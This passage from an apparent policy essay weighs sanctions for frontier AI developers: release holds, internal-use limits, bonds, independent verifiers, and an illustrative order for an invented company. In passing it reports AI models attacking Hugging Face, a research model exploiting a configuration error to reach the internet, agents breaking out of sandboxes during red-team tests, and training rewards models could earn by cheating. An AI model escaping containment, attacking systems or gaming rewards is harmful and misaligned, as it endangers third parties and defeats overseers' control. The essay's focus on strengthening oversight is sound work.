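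A cap might also miss much of what makes a company faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

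A hold on releases is the easiest burden to check, because customers and competitors notice a new model at once, but it is also expensive. Dean Ball, who has worked in the White House, argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that developers recoup a significant part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A release hold also doesn't restrict how a developer tests or uses models internally. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and the models that METR credits with speeding up Anthropic's research are unreleased.

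Limits on internal use address that danger directly. They would also hurt the developer, since Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model told METR that it makes them around 12 times as productive. This figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so it is probably not very accurate. But safety researchers and security teams use the same models, so the regulator would have to list the work that may continue, and the company would have a reason to describe product work as safety work.

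| Burden | Cost to the company | How easily a regulator can check it | Safety work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Very low, unless forfeited | Very easily | None |
| Cap on training compute | High | From logs, after agreeing what counts | Safety training, and monitoring if it counts towards the cap |
| Hold on releases | High, and rising as competitors launch | Very easily | Some learning from real use |
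| Limits on internal use | Probably very high | With difficulty, from internal records | A lot, without exemptions |

A regulator worried about careless testing should therefore combine a release hold with limits on internal use, and add a bond to deter false claims. The hold gives the board a commercial reason to act, and the internal limits reduce the danger while staff improve the safety culture.

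### What the 2026 pauses showed

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own work in 2026, so holds of this kind are at least technically feasible. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Jobs involving safety and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, moved to new, more secure environments first. This is close to the exemption list a regulator would need.

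OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold afterward. The company had separately concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development at that level, and it had never paused AI development for safety reasons before. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

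Anthropic had started earlier, in April, when it froze all changes to the environments it uses to train models by reinforcement learning for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before use. After its summer incidents, it paused some cyber tests and the higher-risk training environments. Nolan (2026) reports that this made it the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

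In every case the company itself decided when to restart:

| Pause | Length | Basis for restarting | Outside check before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training environments, April | About a month | Anthropic's own re-certification | None reported |
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, summer | Two weeks | OpenAI's new isolation, monitoring and alignment measures | None reported |
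| OpenAI's largest planned training run, summer | Until 28 August | OpenAI's new safety and security requirements | None reported |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, summer | Several weeks, longer for some | A new system to detect and block escape attempts | None; METR's review was still only planned |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days | OpenAI's own escape tests and repairs | None reported |

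OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place", but names nobody outside the company who confirmed this. The September pause came closest to a real exit test. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, so OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI fixed these flaws and restarted training on 1 October. The test was demanding enough to find real problems, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and judged the result. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood still hadn't verified OpenAI's patches for the separate flaws they had found in their own summer trial (The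 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

The pauses are weaker evidence about a long sanction, because they lasted only days or weeks and each company could choose a time and scope it could tolerate. OpenAI nevertheless reported "great cost and delays" to its research, which suggests that a nine-month hold would be painful. The restart conditions the companies described were also all technical, and none required anyone to check whether engineers would now feel able to stop a test.

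Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means a company takes enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because it has to, rather than waiting out a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that there is no assurance OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time. A sanction that lasts until an outsider confirms the company has fixed its safety problems would provide that assurance.

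### An illustrative order for an invented company

Ostrel is an invented frontier developer, and the following order is only an illustration. Nobody has tested its thresholds, and a real regulator would have to adjust them after seeing the company's records. It begins with findings that Ostrel can dispute:

> Between January and June, automatic monitors recorded 50 serious anomalies in Ostrel's cyber-testing group. Staff reported only 18 of them within an hour to someone with authority to stop the work. Safety engineers asked managers to pause one test in March and another in May. Managers continued both tests and recorded no reason. In separate interviews with two assessors, 41 of the group's 60 members said they do not expect support if they hold up a test. These weaknesses contributed to an agent entering a hospital supplier's network on 9 June. Ostrel learned of this from the supplier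 six days later.

**Restriction.** Ostrel may not release any system that outperforms its current products on tests chosen by the regulator. It may not let unreleased models act as agents with access to tools, except for safety tasks the regulator has approved. It can still sell its existing products and must keep fixing their security flaws. It must also post a $1 billion bond, which it forfeits if it knowingly certifies a false result. The order refers to performance because developers constantly modify and combine models, which makes it hard to define when the result is a new model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out.

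**Exit conditions.** There are six:

| | What has to be true | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff escalate warnings quickly | At least 36 of 40 within an hour | Simulated anomalies that the verifier plants without notice |
| 2 | Someone outside the project rules on each safety objection before work continues | 12 of 12 cases | Cases the verifier picks from logs and messages, including objections nobody formally filed |
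| 3 | Reviewers catch faulty training and test environments | Serious faults in at most 4 of 200 approved environments | A random sample that the verifier re-examines |
| 4 | Repairs cover every place where a flaw occurs | No further examples found | The verifier's own attempts to break out |
| 5 | People who object don't suffer for it | No unexplained difference in pay, promotion or dismissal | Personnel records of objectors and similar colleagues |
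| 6 | Testers expect support if they hold up a test | 70% of the cyber-testing group | Monthly random survey questions, checked against interviews |

A regulator should calculate the odds of passing before it sets a threshold, as the first one shows. Ostrel has a 95% chance of passing if it really escalates 95% of warnings within an hour, and less than a 2% chance if it escalates only 75%. But if it escalates exactly 90%, it will fail more than a third of the time by chance, so it has to aim higher than the threshold. The third condition is also demanding, given that Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments during its freeze.

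**Verifier.** The regulator appoints the verifier and pays it from a fund that Ostrel contributes to. The verifier can't have worked for Ostrel in the past two years. It chooses whom to interview, can read internal messages about the cases it selects, and sends each draft to the regulator and Ostrel at the same time. Ostrel can remove secrets from the public version but not from the regulator's.

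METR's recent work at Anthropic shows why the last rule matters. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That disclosure is useful to readers, but a regulator deciding whether to lift a sanction needs the evidence itself.

The verifier also has to judge the thresholds independently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If Ostrel and its verifier disagree in this way, the regulator decides and publishes its reasons.

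**Staged release.** The regulator lifts the restriction in stages, after checks on fixed dates:

| Earliest date | Conditions Ostrel must meet | What Ostrel regains |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 3 and 4 | Agents may use tools in environments the verifier has examined |
| Month 6 | 1 to 4 | A 30-day trial release to 500 customers |
| Month 9 | All six | Full release |
| One year after full release | All six, in a new check | The bond, and the end of the order |

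If Ostrel fails, the next check takes place three months later and the remaining dates move back. The regulator has 20 working days to decide after each check. If it misses that deadline, the appeal panel decides instead, so the regulator can't keep the restriction in place by doing nothing.

**Relapse.** The verifier keeps making unannounced checks until the order ends. If Ostrel falls below any of the first four thresholds, it loses what it regained most recently until it passes again. If this happens after a full release, Ostrel can't launch anything further, but customers keep the model they already use unless that model is dangerous.

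**Appeal.** Ostrel can challenge the findings before the order takes effect, and can later challenge any refusal or renewed restriction. It has ten working days to appeal to a panel of three people who serve fixed terms and don't work for the regulator. The panel decides within 30 days, and Ostrel can take questions of law to court afterwards. The restriction stays in force in the meantime unless the panel suspends it.

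### One failed check and one passed

Ostrel passes its first check. At month 6 its own dashboard shows that staff escalated 96% of warnings within an hour, and that 78% of the cyber-testing group now expect support. But when the verifier planted 40 anomalies, staff escalated only 31 in time. The dashboard measured time from when someone opened a formal report, which left out the hours before that.

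Seven of the nine late cases happened at night. The engineer on duty could not wake a director without a product manager's permission, and the product managers were slow to reply. Ostrel had trained its engineers to speak up but had not removed the permission requirement.

The regulator refuses the trial release, and Ostrel appeals. It argues that five of the late cases looked like routine errors that a sensible engineer would ignore. The panel agrees about three of them and removes those from the count. That leaves 31 out of 37, or 84%, still below the required 90%, so the panel upholds the refusal. Ostrel keeps the internal access it regained at month 3.

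By month 9, engineers on duty can stop a run themselves. Staff escalate 38 of the 40 new anomalies in time. The verifier also reads the files on the 14 real runs that engineers have stopped. Nine were false alarms, one of which cost $6 million, and everyone involved still received a normal bonus. This is better evidence than the improved survey score, because the company accepted a real loss without punishing anyone for it. The verifier also picked 12 objections to review, and someone outside the project had ruled on each before work continued, stopping four runs and allowing eight.

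The regulator allows the 30-day trial release. During the trial, the verifier plants more anomalies, because staff who respond well during a hold may behave differently when customers are waiting. Ostrel's full release can now happen in month 12 at the earliest.

### Regulating the company, the model or the harm

Ostrel's order restricts a company because of how the company operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest published case for regulating AI at the company level, though they don't propose a culture sanction. They would regulate any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, a figure they offer only as an example. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier models.

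Some of the dangers they describe come from the company rather than the model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety body. They argue that AI is more like banking than drug making, because a widely used model needs continuous monitoring. A drug usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. The rules they consider range from public disclosure to supervision as intensive as a nuclear plant's, and they don't endorse any particular option.

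In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) proposes regulating mainly by model. His rules would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and regulators could extend them to some smaller models. Regulators would sort models into four risk levels by capability, and each level would trigger prescribed action. For example, a company that expected a model to reach the highest level before its next evaluation would have to stop development until it had adequate protections.

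This approach has two advantages over a culture sanction. Every company with a similar model faces the same requirement, and nobody has to decide what a company's employees believe. But Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger, since smaller models can now do much of what larger ones could. A rule that depends on dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them. And a careful company and a careless one with the same model would face the same rule, although the careless one is more likely to claim protections that don't work. The two approaches can be combined fairly well. Model rules can determine which protections a company needs, and findings about the company can determine whether the supervisor takes its word that they exist.

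Others would leave the methods to the company and hold it responsible for the outcome. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required safety plans and reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages. Liability gives a company a reason to find the cheapest effective precaution, and the regulator doesn't have to judge its culture. But damages of $500 million would be less than three days of Anthropic's reported revenue, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

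A related approach regulates how people use AI rather than how companies build it. Its supporters argue that it leaves developers free to experiment. The approach would have done little about the incidents of 2026, in which the developers' own tests went wrong.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that AI regulation start mostly with broad principles, with close supervision of how companies apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. They warn that specific rules can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. They recommend this approach partly because they think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The Ostrel order follows a version of it. The law would need only a broad principle, such as requiring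 that staff be able to stop dangerous work, and the regulator would set thresholds for one company after studying its failures.

Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes supervised self-regulation modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a government agency. Each AI developer would have a seat on the new body's board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. Industry funding would let the body pay market salaries, and developers could lend it researchers to help write audit rules. It could also require that outside experts attack a model before its release.

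Mark accepts that the industry might capture this body, but replies that every scheme faces this risk and that technology companies already lobby in private. That is a good reason to let the body train verifiers and write tests. The government agency, rather than this body, should decide when Ostrel's hold ends, because Ostrel's rivals would gain from every extra month. They might also be lenient with Ostrel in the hope of similar treatment later.

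### Objections and replies

**AI moves too fast.** Commonwealth Bank carried its add-on for 53 months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task AI can do doubles every 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic estimated roughly four months. At one doubling every four months, task length would double 13 times in 53 months, growing from one hour to 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work. This extrapolation is very uncertain, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. But a repair at the bank's pace would clearly outlast several generations of models.

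Ostrel could regain full release after 12 months, or three doublings, even after failing a check. The conditions mostly concern how people respond to warnings, so they still make sense when the model changes, though the verifier has to keep inventing realistic anomalies. The limits on internal use also slow Ostrel's progress, which gives the staff time to catch up. The schedule can't make assumptions change faster than people gain experience, so if the repair takes longer than 12 months, the hold has to last longer too.

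**Rivals will overtake the company.** In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Mark quotes its explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A sanction differs from a unilateral promise because the regulator can apply the same test to every developer it supervises, and the public is safer if a rival with a healthier culture overtakes Ostrel.

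The reply fails if the rival is just as careless and operates beyond the regulator's reach. A regulator should therefore survey all the large developers before it restricts one, and prefer holds of limited scope to a complete shutdown. International agreement would help more. Anthropic supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier development, but no such system exists yet.

**The company will move abroad.** A company can relocate its head office more easily than its customers. A regulator that controls access to a large market can refuse a new model wherever the company trained it. Ball notes that current investment in data centres assumes customers almost everywhere, so losing a major market would be very costly. The company might instead try to split into smaller firms to escape the law. Courts and bank regulators already have tests for treating firms under common control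 as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Internal use is a harder problem, because a developer could move its most dangerous tests to a friendlier country and a release hold would not reveal this. The order would have to cover the company's testing worldwide, which works only if the verifier can read the logs.

**There aren't enough competent verifiers.** METR has investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring and assessed Anthropic's research. In October Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Depending so heavily on one small nonprofit would repeat the problem Australian regulators have with Promontory.

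If each of Ostrel's five checks takes six people eight weeks, they add up to 240 working weeks over two years. Supervising two such companies would therefore take only about five people working full time. Only the third and fourth conditions require advanced knowledge of AI, and inspectors from nuclear power or banking could do most of the interviews and read the personnel files. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given outside assessors access to their most capable internal models, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

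Finding staff for the regulator may be harder. Ball wrote that he knew nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience, and that senior officials had fired a new head of the government's AI testing centre within days. Paying market salaries, as Mark suggests, would help recruit staff but would not stop senior officials from firing them.

**Sanctions may come too late to prevent irreversible harm.** A sanction usually follows a failure, and an AI developer's first serious failure could be the last warning before a catastrophe. Testing before release offers limited protection, since Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly its models would behave in the cyber incidents.

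This objection is the hardest to answer. A regulator can reduce the problem by acting on near misses and weak escalation before anyone gets hurt, and by imposing a temporary hold while it investigates. Neither measure is enough for a risk that no company should take even once, so there a culture sanction has to supplement rules, such as those Ayobami proposes, that forbid training or release until protections exist.

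**Companies will hide their failures.** If an incident report can lead to a nine-month hold, managers have a reason not to write it. Developers can also have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the redacted details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

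The Ostrel order reduces the incentive to hide problems by giving the regulator the unredacted report and by planting anomalies that the company can't keep out of the count. A regulator should also promise that an incident reported promptly and in full will not by itself trigger a hold. The findings against Ostrel depend on slow responses and ignored objections, not on the number of anomalies. A company could still conceal an incident that no outsider noticed, though strong whistleblower protection and forfeiture of the bond would make this riskier.

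**Politicians will misuse a vague standard.** "Unsafe culture" could easily become a pretext for punishing a company that has annoyed the government. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when, according to Ball, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. He considered the fears legitimate, but nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission for a broad release, so the administration would refuse every request.

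Ball objects to a hold without exit conditions, and the Ostrel order includes them. It also limits the findings to specific safety decisions, so a regulator couldn't use it to object to the political opinions in a model's output. Written thresholds and deadlines make it harder for the regulator to add new demands after the company has met the old ones. A determined government could still appoint a compliant verifier or fill the appeal panel with allies. Fixed terms and published reasons would make such interference easier to see, and the company would have the right to challenge it in court.
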